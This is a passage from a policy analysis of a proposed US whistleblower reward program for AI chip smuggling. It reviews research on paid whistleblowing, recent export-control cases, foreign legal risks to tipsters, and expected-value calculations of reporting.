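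The deadlines in the Senate bill cover the early stages, such as deciding within 60 days whether a report is credible. They would not speed up award decisions, for which CFTC whistleblowers have waited years. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2019 would have given the CFTC one year to decide most claims, and Congress could set a similar limit for Commerce. But without enough staff, Commerce might meet such a deadline by denying difficult claims.

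A presumption of 30 percent for small awards would make a one-year limit more realistic. Nine of BIS's ten civil fines for export violations in fiscal 2025 were small enough to fall under the CFTC's $5 million threshold. If tips had led to all ten, Commerce would have had to work out an exact percentage only for Cadence, unless a tipster had taken part in the violation or waited too long to report it.

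## What research shows about paying for tips

The SEC and CFTC can count their tips and awards, but the counts do not show how many people would have reported without a reward or how much fraud the programs prevented. Researchers cannot observe either directly, because undetected violations and unsent tips leave no record. Each study therefore needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and its conclusions are only as reliable as that comparison. The main studies concern fraud, mostly in the United States, so applying their findings to chip smuggling means extrapolating.

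### Do rewards bring more or better tips?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light. They started from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, removed the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud. For the energy company Enron, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

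Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute this gap largely to the False Claims Act. The US government pays for much of the country's healthcare, so hospital employees who know of overbilling can often bring qui tam suits. The successful plaintiffs in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

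The study compares healthcare employees with employees in other industries, which differ from healthcare in more than the chance of a reward. For example, ordinary staff may find false bills easier to spot than false accounts. The study controls for some differences between industries but can't rule out all such explanations. The healthcare sample is also small. Judging from the percentages, about one case in nine came from healthcare, so the 41 percent represents only about ten whistleblowers.

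Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led more employees to expose fraud. They had only a few years of cases to examine after the law passed, but the result suggests that a ban on retaliation may do little without a reward.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found a better comparison group. Each US appeals court interprets federal law for the district courts in its region, so a lawsuit under the False Claims Act can be worth more in one region than in another. Three rulings made these lawsuits more lucrative:

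- In 1994, an appeals court limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined.
- In 2002, another court let plaintiffs recover more than they had alleged in their first complaint.
- In 2007, a third court allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses.

The study compared district courts in these regions with district courts elsewhere, before and after each ruling. The judges were not responding to the number of local whistleblowers, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment.

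The affected courts received 6.9 percent more whistleblower lawsuits. An average court received fewer than three a year, so the increase was about one lawsuit per court every four or five years. The additional lawsuits do not seem to have been weaker than the others. The share that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2 percent, the share that settled rose by 3 percent, and the department's investigations took 36.5 percent longer. Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign that the information was worth pursuing, though the cases may have been more complicated.

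This is good evidence that people respond to money, but it shows the effect of increasing an existing reward, not of introducing one. The sample of 5,138 lawsuits also leaves out about 2,500 from the same period that were still under seal. The result is still relevant to whether the Stop Stealing our Chips Act should say that Commerce "may" or "shall" pay awards. Requiring payment would raise the award a tipster could expect without changing the percentage, so it should bring in more tips.

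### Does reporting pay?

Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. In the long term, the whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500 lower, a loss of 8.6 percent. The researchers estimated an expected reward of about $140,000 by multiplying three numbers:

**18.5 percent chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20 percent share ≈ $140,000**

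That would replace more than 20 years of lost income. But the same calculation implies that more than four out of five lawsuits earn the whistleblower nothing, and those who were paid waited four years on average. The rewards therefore compensate whistleblowers as a group, but most individuals bear the loss without one. The income figure is also indirect, estimated from the median income of each person's neighborhood.

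### Rewards in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can observe every violation and every decision to stay silent. For *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They assigned some to small "firms" with one manager and two employees, while the others played members of the public.

The employees earned money for their firm by solving addition problems. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by solving harder problems or by "breaking the law," which took money from each member of the public. The employees received part of the fund, so they profited from the crime, much as a salesperson at a reseller might earn a bonus on an illegal sale.

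Each employee had to say in advance whether he would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost him $2.50 and led to a $7 fine for the manager. In some sessions, the employee received a $5 reward, which left him $2.50 better off.

Across sessions, the researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money and whether the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

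| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, could not respond | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, could respond | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, could not respond | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, could respond | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four conditions and made no difference in the fourth. Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why. Employees may have felt a stronger moral duty to report when the victims knew of their loss, and payment may have weakened this motive. But that does not explain why rewards worked so well when the same victims could send a smiling face.

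Each percentage comes from only about 26 people, so it is a rough estimate. An employee who reports a smuggler to BIS would also risk losing their job and getting no reward, and participants faced neither risk.

In other laboratory work, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) also found that rewards increased reporting. A simple command to report helped too, but fines for staying silent worked best. People who profited from the misconduct reported it less often than people it harmed. This is discouraging for efforts to get tips about chip smuggling, because nearly everyone who sees it from inside either profits from it or is unaffected.

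### When money backfires

The best evidence against rewards comes from Afghanistan. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 school employees in a confidential phone survey whether their colleagues had been absent. Fiorin offered some of them, chosen at random, money for each absent colleague they reported. Fiorin also told some employees that the government might see their reports and punish the absentees, and promised others that it would not.

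When colleagues could be punished, offering money lowered the share of employees who filed a report from 15 to 10 percent, but the same offer raised it from 6 to 12 percent when colleagues could not be punished. Since the sum was the same, the offer can't have reduced reporting just because it was too small. Fiorin concludes that people were willing to report a colleague for the good of the school but objected to being paid to hurt one.

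A later survey supports this explanation. About 42 percent of the employees thought it was wrong to report absent colleagues for no payment, and 69 percent thought it was wrong to do it for money. The offer backfired only in schools where most employees disapproved of paid reporting.

Because the offers were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between industries, but it is weaker evidence about smuggling. Missing a day of school is a much smaller offense than diverting servers worth millions of dollars, and a share of a large fine might overcome objections that a payment for a phone survey could not.

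*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment with a result similar to Fiorin's, in which financial rewards discouraged reporting in certain contexts. Kelly, Lennard and Tian studied companies' internal reporting programs and found that "prosocial" rewards, which do not enrich the whistleblower, motivated people at least as much as cash. If that holds outside companies, Commerce could motivate some people more by explaining what smuggled chips are used for than by advertising the size of its awards.

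### The British objection

In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's regulatory arm advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. According to Butler and colleagues, the regulators argued that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Butler and colleagues call this incorrect, and the research by Dyck and colleagues was already available.

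Still, a comparison based on about ten healthcare whistleblowers was weak evidence for a national program, so the regulators had reason to be cautious, even though they were wrong to say there was no evidence. Their argument is much weaker today because the study of appeals court rulings and the main studies of deterrence all came out later.

Other British agencies do pay for tips. The competition authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels to £250,000 in 2023. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced rewards of 15 to 30 percent of the additional tax it collects in large cases.

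### Do tips improve enforcement?

A program could attract many tips that do little to help investigators. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) examined SEC and Justice Department cases about misleading financial statements in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*. They identified the cases that involved whistleblowers partly from 934 complaints by employees who said their employers had retaliated against them for reporting financial misconduct.

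Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher fines for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives than cases without a known whistleblower. Insiders may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would lead to harsher penalties anyway, so the study can't show that the tips caused the difference. It also covers only cases the government decided to bring, so it can't show how many violations tips helped the government discover.

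The employees' complaints date from 2002 to 2010, before the SEC's current reward program began. The study therefore provides evidence that insiders are useful, but little evidence about whether paying them makes them more useful.

An earlier version of the research, summarized on the legal analysis website JD Supra, identified 145 cases with whistleblowers and credited the whistleblowers with more than $16 billion in additional penalties, or about $110 million per case. It also found that whistleblowers lengthened investigation and enforcement by ten months on average. The published version reports that regulators begin proceedings sooner when a whistleblower is involved.

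These findings could both be true if an insider helps the agency start a case quickly but then gives it more to investigate. Dey and colleagues found longer Justice Department investigations, which fits this explanation. Good tips can take a lot of staff time, so an agency that budgets only for screening out bad tips will be short of investigators.

*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025, preliminary draft) tracks tips and the inspections that result from them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, issued press releases about violations only when the penalty exceeded a certain amount. The draft compares counties where OSHA issued a press release with counties in the same state where it found a violation but the penalty was too low for a press release.

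In the six months after a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 percent. Inspections rose by 14 percent, and OSHA found 21 percent more violations. OSHA offered no rewards for tips, so publicity alone brought in useful information. The effect disappeared after about six months and was significant only when news outlets covered the press release.

BIS could copy this cheaply by publicizing cases that began with a tip, with or without a reward program. But it should expect a smaller response, because workers who report smuggling aren't protecting their own safety, as those who report unsafe machinery are.

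### Do reward programs deter violations?

If rewards make reporting more likely, they may deter some managers from breaking the law. Deterrence could be a program's most valuable effect, but it is also the hardest to measure. For example, Dodd-Frank applied to almost all US public companies at once, which left few unaffected companies for comparison.

Berger and Lee addressed this problem by comparing companies that already faced some risk from paid whistleblowers with companies that first faced it when the SEC's program began. Before 2011, some states had their own versions of the False Claims Act that covered financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, the company could be defrauding the state when it deceived its shareholders, and a whistleblower could be paid for reporting it.

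The estimated probability of fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the others. In a separate test, it fell by 11.5 percent after companies became exposed to the state laws. The drop was larger where those laws gave whistleblowers stronger financial incentives, which makes it more likely that the money contributed to the decline.

The study measured fraud with the F-score, a statistical estimate of how likely a company is to have manipulated its accounts. The score can detect suspicious patterns but does not prove fraud, so the result may partly reflect more cautious accounting by honest companies. The design also assumes that managers knew the state laws could apply to them, which is not obvious because the laws reached them through a pension fund.

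*The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2023) found signs that the SEC's program also deters insider trading. The study compared companies where the program had a large effect on the likelihood of whistleblowing with companies where the effect was smaller. At the more affected companies, corporate insiders' profits from buying shares fell relative to the others, and insiders made fewer sales before bad news. This evidence is also indirect, because insiders can trade legally, and lower profits do not show that any particular trade would have been a crime.

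The largest estimate comes from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined four groups of successful False Claims Act lawsuits, each about one kind of overbilling. To estimate what Medicare would have spent without each group of lawsuits, Leder-Luis combined spending on similar kinds of care that the lawsuits did not affect.

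The lawsuits brought in $1.9 billion in settlements, and Medicare's spending over the next five years was about $18.9 billion lower than the estimate. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all whistleblower lawsuits under the act in 2018. If the estimate is right, deterrence saved about ten times the amount of the settlements.

That ratio is a poor forecast for a typical case, because the four groups were among the largest successful ones and their savings varied widely. The study also measures the effect of these lawsuits, not of a reward law, since the government might have discovered some of the same frauds without the law.

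### How companies can adapt

Managers who fear whistleblowers can also try to keep information from them. *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025) studied listed foreign companies with US operations. It compared companies that had registered with the SEC, and were therefore subject to its reward program, with those that had not.

After the program began, the registered companies cut their US-based accountants by 7 percent more than the others. They did not cut other US staff, and their US sales did not fall, so they were not simply leaving the country. They hired fewer new accountants but kept senior ones, perhaps because dismissing an accountant who knows the company's secrets is especially risky. The cuts were larger at companies more exposed to corruption and in cases where US regulators had weaker ties with foreign authorities.

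The registered companies' financial reporting also got worse, on measures that included the F-score Berger and Lee used. Companies that choose to register with the SEC may differ from others in ways the study could not fully adjust for. But if the study's results are right, the same program reduced accounting fraud at American companies and encouraged some foreign ones to hide it better.

### Which results apply to chip smuggling

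None of these studies examined export controls, customs or sanctions. FinCEN's program for sanctions tips would be the closest test, but it appears to have paid no awards, so researchers have little to measure.

The research applies best to large US exporters and server builders. Like the companies in most of the studies, they have many employees, money to pay fines and managers with careers to protect. A reward program should bring BIS more inside information about them, and the fear of a tip should make their managers more careful about suspicious customers. The size of the effect is unknown, because a 12 to 22 percent fall in an accounting score can't be converted into a number of smuggled servers.

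The evidence is much less encouraging for small foreign resellers. For the Malaysian reseller in the earlier example, which could pay only $2 million, the award would be $200,000 to $600,000. If tips succeeded as often as the lawsuits in Dey and colleagues' calculation, the expected award would be $37,000 to $111,000, compared with $140,000 under the False Claims Act. If the government could collect nothing, the expected award would be zero. Since people respond to larger rewards, there is reason to expect few additional tips about these companies.

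Tips about them would also be harder to use. The SEC and the Justice Department can demand documents and question employees in the United States, while BIS often needs a foreign government's help to do the same in Malaysia. A tipster who brings documents would solve part of this problem, so tips could be more valuable to BIS in the cases where it is least able to reward them.

Deterrence should be weaker too, because the owners of a shell company can escape a fine by closing it and opening another, which a listed company can't easily do. The owners might still fear prison, especially if they travel to countries that would extradite them to the United States.

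Smuggling also requires a buyer, a broker, a reseller and often a forwarder to trust one another, so it resembles a cartel or a bribery scheme more than accounting fraud. In a 2012 laboratory experiment by Bigoni and others, described by Butler and colleagues, rewarding the first member to report a cartel led to frequent reports and strongly discouraged participants from forming cartels. In a 2017 experiment by Abbink and Wu, rewards and amnesty strongly deterred one-time bribery deals but were less effective when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly.

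By this reasoning, a reward program might make a broker hesitate to deal with a stranger but do less to break up a network whose members have worked together for years. The effect could be weaker than in the bribery experiment because the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act offers no amnesty.

Moral objections to reporting colleagues could matter more at a small reseller than at a large exporter. Its employees may be friends or relatives, and a report could send one of them to prison. Some may also see nothing wrong with selling chips to China. For them, a reward would not displace a sense of duty to report, but it would have to be persuasive enough on its own.

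The financial return that Leder-Luis found should not carry over to export controls at all. Medicare saved money because the government had been paying the false bills, but the Treasury saves nothing when a smuggler stops sending servers to China. The benefit is that China gets less computing power, and the value of that depends on how much the export controls achieve.

Smugglers would probably adapt, as the foreign companies in Lin and colleagues' study seem to have done. Staff moved out of the United States could still receive an award, because the bill also covers foreigners. But smugglers could tell fewer people where the servers were going, hire only relatives, or split the work so that no employee saw both the original order and the final delivery. These precautions would make tips rarer but would also make it harder to move thousands of servers at a time.

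## Whether insiders at resellers and logistics firms would come forward

Smuggling thousands of servers takes more people than prosecutors usually charge. They charged three people in the Supermicro case, but others had to repack the real servers, supply thousands of fake ones and find buyers in China. Whether any of them would have reported to BIS for a reward depends on how much they knew, how guilty they were and what they risked by reporting.

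### What each insider can see

Grunewald expects tips from employees of exporters, server builders, distributors, resellers and data center operators. Freight forwarders and banks also handle part of each deal. The insiders who see the most of a smuggling operation are often the ones most involved in carrying it out.

| Position | What the person sees | Evidence they could supply | Their own legal exposure |
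|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager at a server builder | Who really negotiates an order and whether the customer could use it | Emails and chats about the true buyer | High if they pushed the deal through |
| Compliance officer at a server builder | Customer papers, audits and shipments on hold | Audit files, suspicious leases, records of who lifted a hold | Low unless they ignored clear warnings |
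| Reseller employee | Both the purchase and the onward sale | Two sets of invoices that name different end users | High at a small firm where everyone helps |
| Freight forwarder or customs broker | Weights, declared contents and the next address | Delivery orders and customs entries | High if they knew an entry was false |
| Warehouse worker | Crates, labels and serial numbers | Photographs and names of coworkers | Low for moving crates, higher for changing labels |
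| Data center technician | Which servers arrived and work | Serial numbers, power records, pictures of empty racks | Low |
| Bank employee | Who pays and from where | Payment records | Low unless they ignored clear warnings |

Supermicro's compliance staff had grounds for suspicion but apparently no proof. They put holds on shipments and began audits as a Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, increased its orders, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say co-founder Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, worked to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data center space. During one inspection, a company auditor was allegedly away from the site while the buyer paid for his entertainment,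 according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

A compliance officer could have given BIS the leases, the audit reports and the date each hold ended. These might have justified a surprise inspection. The encrypted messages about delivery addresses in China would have proved far more, but only the alleged smugglers had them.

Forwarders may know less about their cargo than their position suggests. In the Texas case, a Chinese logistics company hired an American one to store and move pallets, and usually told it only their number, weight and dimensions. But a representative of the American company once watched "engineers" open a shipment and saw that everything inside carried the Nvidia name. According to BIS agent O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the representative gave investigators photographs, delivery orders and details that helped them identify three of the engineers.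 Every shipment had gone on to the same New York warehouse, so agents could tell where to look next even from these limited records.

The engineers' real job was to replace Nvidia's labels. One of them told agents he had done this four or five times for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a Brooklyn technology company, who paid him in cash or by check. He received the warehouse addresses in a group chat of 20 to 30 people and did not know where the boxes went, so he could have reported the relabeling but could not have identified the buyer in China. But he had seen videos on Chinese platforms about the export ban, and he suspected that the work "was not a good thing."

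If a cloud company claims to have 10,000 chips at a site, a data center technician there can say whether the racks are empty. Dummy servers may fool a visiting inspector, but they won't fool a technician who has to run them. He may not realize that chips are missing, though, if nobody has told him how many the company bought.

Bank employees can see payments that suggest smuggling. Alan Hsu, who pleaded guilty to smuggling, and his Houston company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. An employee at his bank could have noticed that money from China was paying for chips supposedly meant for customers elsewhere. But banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. If a bank has already done so, Commerce may have the facts, and the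 employee's tip would then no longer be original.

### Outsiders who could work it out

A salesperson at an honest reseller may lose a deal to a rival that buys far more servers than its declared customers could use. She could give price quotes and the customers' names to the Commerce Department. Her company could not claim an award, so she would have to report as an individual, and her employer might object to her using its documents.

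Researchers can compare customs records with satellite pictures of data centers, or take apart a finished chip, as TechInsights did with one of Huawei's. Short sellers do similar work. Anyone who wanted an award would need to report their findings before publishing them.

Journalists have interviewed smugglers and visited their warehouses, so some reporters could supply original information, but few are likely to. A reporter who sold material to the government would have trouble persuading new sources to talk and might expose earlier ones.

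Outsiders risk much less than insiders because they do not work for the smuggler. Even a small chance of an award could be worth a few weeks of their time. But their tips will often be less useful, because the data available to them rarely show what a seller knew.

### How the recent cases began

Prosecutors have disclosed a lot about how smugglers worked but little about who first alerted the government. The table covers the main cases in which it is at least partly public how the government found out.

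| Case | Who allegedly knew or could have known | Known tip before the investigation? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | A co-founder, a Taiwan manager, a broker, executives at the buyer, other brokers | No | Not public |
| Texas network | Company owners, a chief executive, relabelers, contacts in China | No | Origin not public; a logistics representative later helped agents find pallets |
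| Servers sent through Singapore | Executives at the companies that bought them | Yes, anonymous | The tip |
| Megaspeed | Unclear | No | Commerce's monitoring |
| TSMC dies for Huawei | People at Huawei's front companies | No | TechInsights' teardown |

Only one of the five is known to have begun with a tip, and nobody has established that an insider sent it. But prosecutors often keep an informant's existence secret, so an insider may have started the Supermicro or Texas investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the Supermicro charges, does not explain how the FBI or BIS learned of the scheme.

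That announcement does show how many people could have exposed it. A logistics company allegedly moved Supermicro's servers into unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Thousands of dummy servers then took their place in rented warehouses, where company auditors inspected them in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed the broker Willy Sun and another man preparing the dummies. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. Anyone with access to that footage had excellent evidence, but prosecutors have not said who gave it to them.

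Prior (2026) reports in *Super Micro Computer (NASDAQ: SMCI) Contractor Pleads Guilty* that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. He may now be able to tell prosecutors a great deal, but he pleaded guilty only after his arrest. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

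Supermicro had a chance to find the alleged scheme in 2024, when a board member reviewed 11 export transactions after the company's auditor, EY, resigned. The review found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade the rules or knew of any diversion. The alleged smuggling was under way at the time, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Any employee who knew about it either did not speak to the reviewers or did not convince them.

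Supermicro (2026) announced that a second internal investigation, which ended in August 2026, had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company also disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, and fired some of them. It has not said whether any of them knew about smuggling, but if they did, people in three departments could have tipped off BIS.

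Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August over illegal exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. They allegedly helped forge documents to hide the exports. If the charges are true, insiders at large companies joined the scheme even though they knew enough to earn a substantial award for reporting it.

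The Texas case is the most informative about witnesses because the court papers describe three of them. On May 10, 2025, the logistics representative told agents that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were coming. Two days later, agents saw people there putting on labels with a fake company's name. Police arrested one relabeler later that month on an immigration charge, and he then described his work. The third witness, who had removed Nvidia labels himself, worked at a Virginia IT company whose chief executive, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped the smugglers. BIS agent Fox (2025) says in *Criminal Complaint* that law enforcement approached this employee and that he was not talking in exchange for money or leniency.

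The Senate text rewards only people who come forward before a government official asks them for the information. At least two of these three witnesses would have earned nothing under it, because agents approached the IT employee and questioned the relabeler after his arrest. The logistics representative would have qualified only if he had contacted the government first. A reward program would have helped here if it had persuaded one of them to call BIS months earlier.

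Many of the alleged smugglers also ran the companies involved. Hsu and Gong owned theirs and Yuan ran his. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in October 2026 authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers. IAPS notes that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report internally, but at companies like these an internal report could go straight to the smuggler.

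### What the law abroad allows

A foreign employee could receive an award under the bill but would probably have no protection in a US court if his employer fired him for reporting. The leading case is *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens*. Liu, a Taiwanese compliance officer for Siemens in China, told his superiors that colleagues were making corrupt payments in China and North Korea. Siemens fired him, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. In August 2014, the Second Circuit appeals court ruled against him because US laws apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and Congress had not done so for Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation. The court also decided that Siemens's share listing in New York was not enough to bring his case under the ban.

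The following month, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to a tipster living abroad. It reasoned that the reward rules serve a different purpose, helping to enforce US law. Foreigners can therefore win SEC awards even if they can't sue over retaliation abroad.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act could produce the same split. The Senate text says that foreigners can be whistleblowers, and ECRA reaches conduct abroad, so a lawyer could argue that the ban on retaliation must reach abroad too. But the definition makes sense even if it covers only foreigners working in the US, such as a Taiwanese engineer in California. The Supreme Court also held in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) that a right to sue does not automatically reach as far as the law it enforces. Congress could settle the question for the overseas staff of American companies in one sentence. It could do less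 for employees of a Malaysian reseller, because a US court would struggle to make the reseller pay.

Local law would then decide how safe a tipster is, and it varies.

Singapore has no general law that protects private-sector whistleblowers. An employee who copies company records could be sued for breach of confidence, or prosecuted if he accessed a computer system without permission. Bank employees face a greater risk because they can be imprisoned for up to three years for disclosing customer information without a legal exception. Since Singapore does not enforce US export controls, an employee is legally safer reporting a false declaration to its police than reporting an illegal export to BIS.

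Malaysia has had a whistleblower law since 2010. It offers confidentiality, immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over the disclosure, and protection against retaliation. But it covers only reports to Malaysian enforcement agencies, not reports to BIS, and a person who took part in the wrongdoing can lose the protection. In July 2025, Malaysia began to require permits for exports and transshipments of advanced US AI chips, so sending them secretly to China can now break Malaysian law as well. An employee could report this to a Malaysian agency and be protected. To stay eligible for a US award, he would need to tell Commerce before that agency passed on his information or questioned him.

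Whistleblowers in Malaysia who go outside the official channels can be prosecuted. In 2018, a court sentenced the opposition politician Rafizi Ramli and a former bank clerk to 30 months in prison for disclosing the bank records of a company at the center of a political scandal. A higher court overturned both convictions the next year, but by then the clerk had spent years as a defendant.

Taiwan's whistleblower law, in force since July 2025, covers government bodies and state-controlled companies but not ordinary private employers, so it would not protect a salesperson at Supermicro's Taiwan office. Taiwan also punishes theft of trade secrets with up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the thief intends to use them abroad. The crime requires intent to profit illegally or harm the owner. An employer could cite a whistleblower award as evidence of that intent, although records of smuggling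 probably would not qualify as a legitimate trade secret.

China poses the greatest legal danger to insiders. Its criminal law punishes people who illegally give state secrets or intelligence to foreign organizations, with sentences of five to ten years in ordinary cases and up to life in the worst. In 2023, China widened its counterespionage law to cover other documents and data related to "national security and interests." The authorities could easily decide that this covers a list of AI servers at a military contractor. They might decide the same about a private AI company's list, and a tipster could not know in advance whether they would.

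Two other Chinese laws could apply even if the information is not secret. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids people from helping to carry out "discriminatory" foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens and organizations, and lets those harmed sue. The Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

Chinese criminal law also applies to Chinese citizens abroad. All three engineers whom agents identified in the Texas case were Chinese nationals. Even one who never planned to return might have worried about his family. Still, China is among the SEC's top foreign sources of tips, so some people report despite these laws. But exposing a fraud against shareholders is probably safer than helping Washington keep chips out of China.

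Breaking one of these foreign laws would not automatically disqualify a tipster from an award. The Senate text excludes information obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law, but does not mention foreign law. A bank clerk in Singapore who broke one of these laws could therefore claim an award, though the Singapore authorities could still prosecute her.

### Could a participant get paid and stay out of prison?

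The bill lets Commerce pay some people who took part in a violation, but it gives nobody immunity. Only prosecutors can promise not to bring charges, so a participant could get both a reward and protection from prosecution but would have to negotiate the protection separately.

A careful participant would first hire a defense lawyer, who would describe the evidence to prosecutors without naming the client. If the prosecutors were interested, the client could speak under a limited agreement, in which they usually promise not to use his words directly against him at trial but may use them to find other evidence. They would decide whether to offer a non-prosecution agreement, a lighter charge or nothing only after hearing what he knows.

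The award rules make this harder. To qualify, the participant must submit a sworn report before any official asks him for the information. Reporting first gives the government a signed account of his own crime, but if he negotiates first, a prosecutor's questions could count as a request and disqualify him. His lawyer would want to file the report and obtain the agreement on the same day, which would require Commerce and the Justice Department to cooperate.

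The federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, which brought the Supermicro case, announced a policy in 2024 of not prosecuting some people who reveal corporate crimes it doesn't already know about. The policy excludes chief executives and finance chiefs and did not name export offenses. Congress or the Justice Department could extend such an offer to the first person who reports a smuggling network. A forwarder who falsified customs entries might value that protection more than the reward money.

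US prosecutors cannot make promises on behalf of Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan, so a broker in Malaysia could reach an agreement with prosecutors in New York and still face charges at home.

Payment could also make a participant a less credible witness. Fox's statement that the IT employee was not talking for money or leniency made the employee's account easier to believe. A defense lawyer could tell a jury that a paid witness stood to earn millions from a large fine. That would matter less if the witness supplied documents, because a reward doesn't make an invoice any less genuine.

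For some participants, permission to stay in the United States could be a stronger reason to report than a small chance of an award in six years. The IT employee was seeking permanent residence, and the relabeler had entered the country illegally. The bill does not offer permission to stay. The government can give visas to some witnesses in criminal cases, but the main category allows only 200 a year.

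### When reporting is worth it

For someone who cares only about money and safety, reporting makes sense if:

**chance that the agency acts × chance that it collects a penalty × award, discounted for delay > lost income + legal risk + physical risk**

The chance of receiving an award has to account for whether Commerce credits the tip and decides to pay. Each risk is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size in dollars.

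Suppose two people know about smuggling but did not take part in it. The first is a manager at a US server company that knowingly sold $50 million of servers to a front for Chinese buyers and could pay a $100 million fine. The second works for the small Malaysian reseller in the earlier example, and the government could collect at most $2 million from that company. Each would receive 20 percent of the penalty collected from their employer after six years.

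The chances, the award percentage, the 5 percent discount rate and all the costs below are assumptions, not estimates from data. The manager earns $250,000 a year and has a 50 percent chance of losing his job, which would cost him $1 million over his career. The Malaysian employee earns $15,000, has the same chance of losing his job and would need a year to find other work.

| | US manager | Malaysian employee |
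|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agency acts and accepts the claim | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that it then collects | 90% | 30% |
| Award | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Expected award, discounted for six years | $1.34 million | $4,500 |
| Lost income | $500,000 | $7,500 |
| Legal risk | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Physical risk | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $600,000 | $17,500 |

The manager's expected award is more than twice his expected cost, and it would still cover that cost if the chance that the agency acts fell to about 4.5 percent. But he has a 91 percent chance of getting nothing, so a cautious person with a mortgage might stay silent.

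Reporting might no longer be worthwhile if the insider were guilty himself. Suppose he had approved the sales, faced a 20 percent chance of prison if he reported, and would pay $5 million to avoid prison. That risk would add $1 million to his costs, which would then exceed the expected award. A credible promise not to prosecute him would remove the added cost. Doubling the percentage paid to tipsters would not be an option.

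For the Malaysian employee, the expected award is about a quarter of the cost of reporting. His two chances multiply to a 1.5 percent chance of an award, which would have to reach about 6 percent for reporting to pay. At the 18.5 percent success rate of False Claims Act lawsuits, his expected award would be about $55,000, and he would have good reason to report. The calculation therefore depends more on whether BIS can investigate and collect in Malaysia than on his salary or courage.

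It also depends on whom he can implicate. If he had emails that could lead to the US server company's $100 million fine, even a 2 percent chance that BIS would act on them would make his expected award about $269,000, or 15 times his costs.

A small payment when charges are filed would not fix the problem for him. The Justice Department's fraud program pays up to $30,000 at that stage, but a 5 percent chance of $30,000 is worth only $1,500. Lowering his risk might help more. If he could report anonymously and nobody could trace the documents to him, most of the $17,500 cost would disappear, though at a firm with six employees the owner might guess who had talked.

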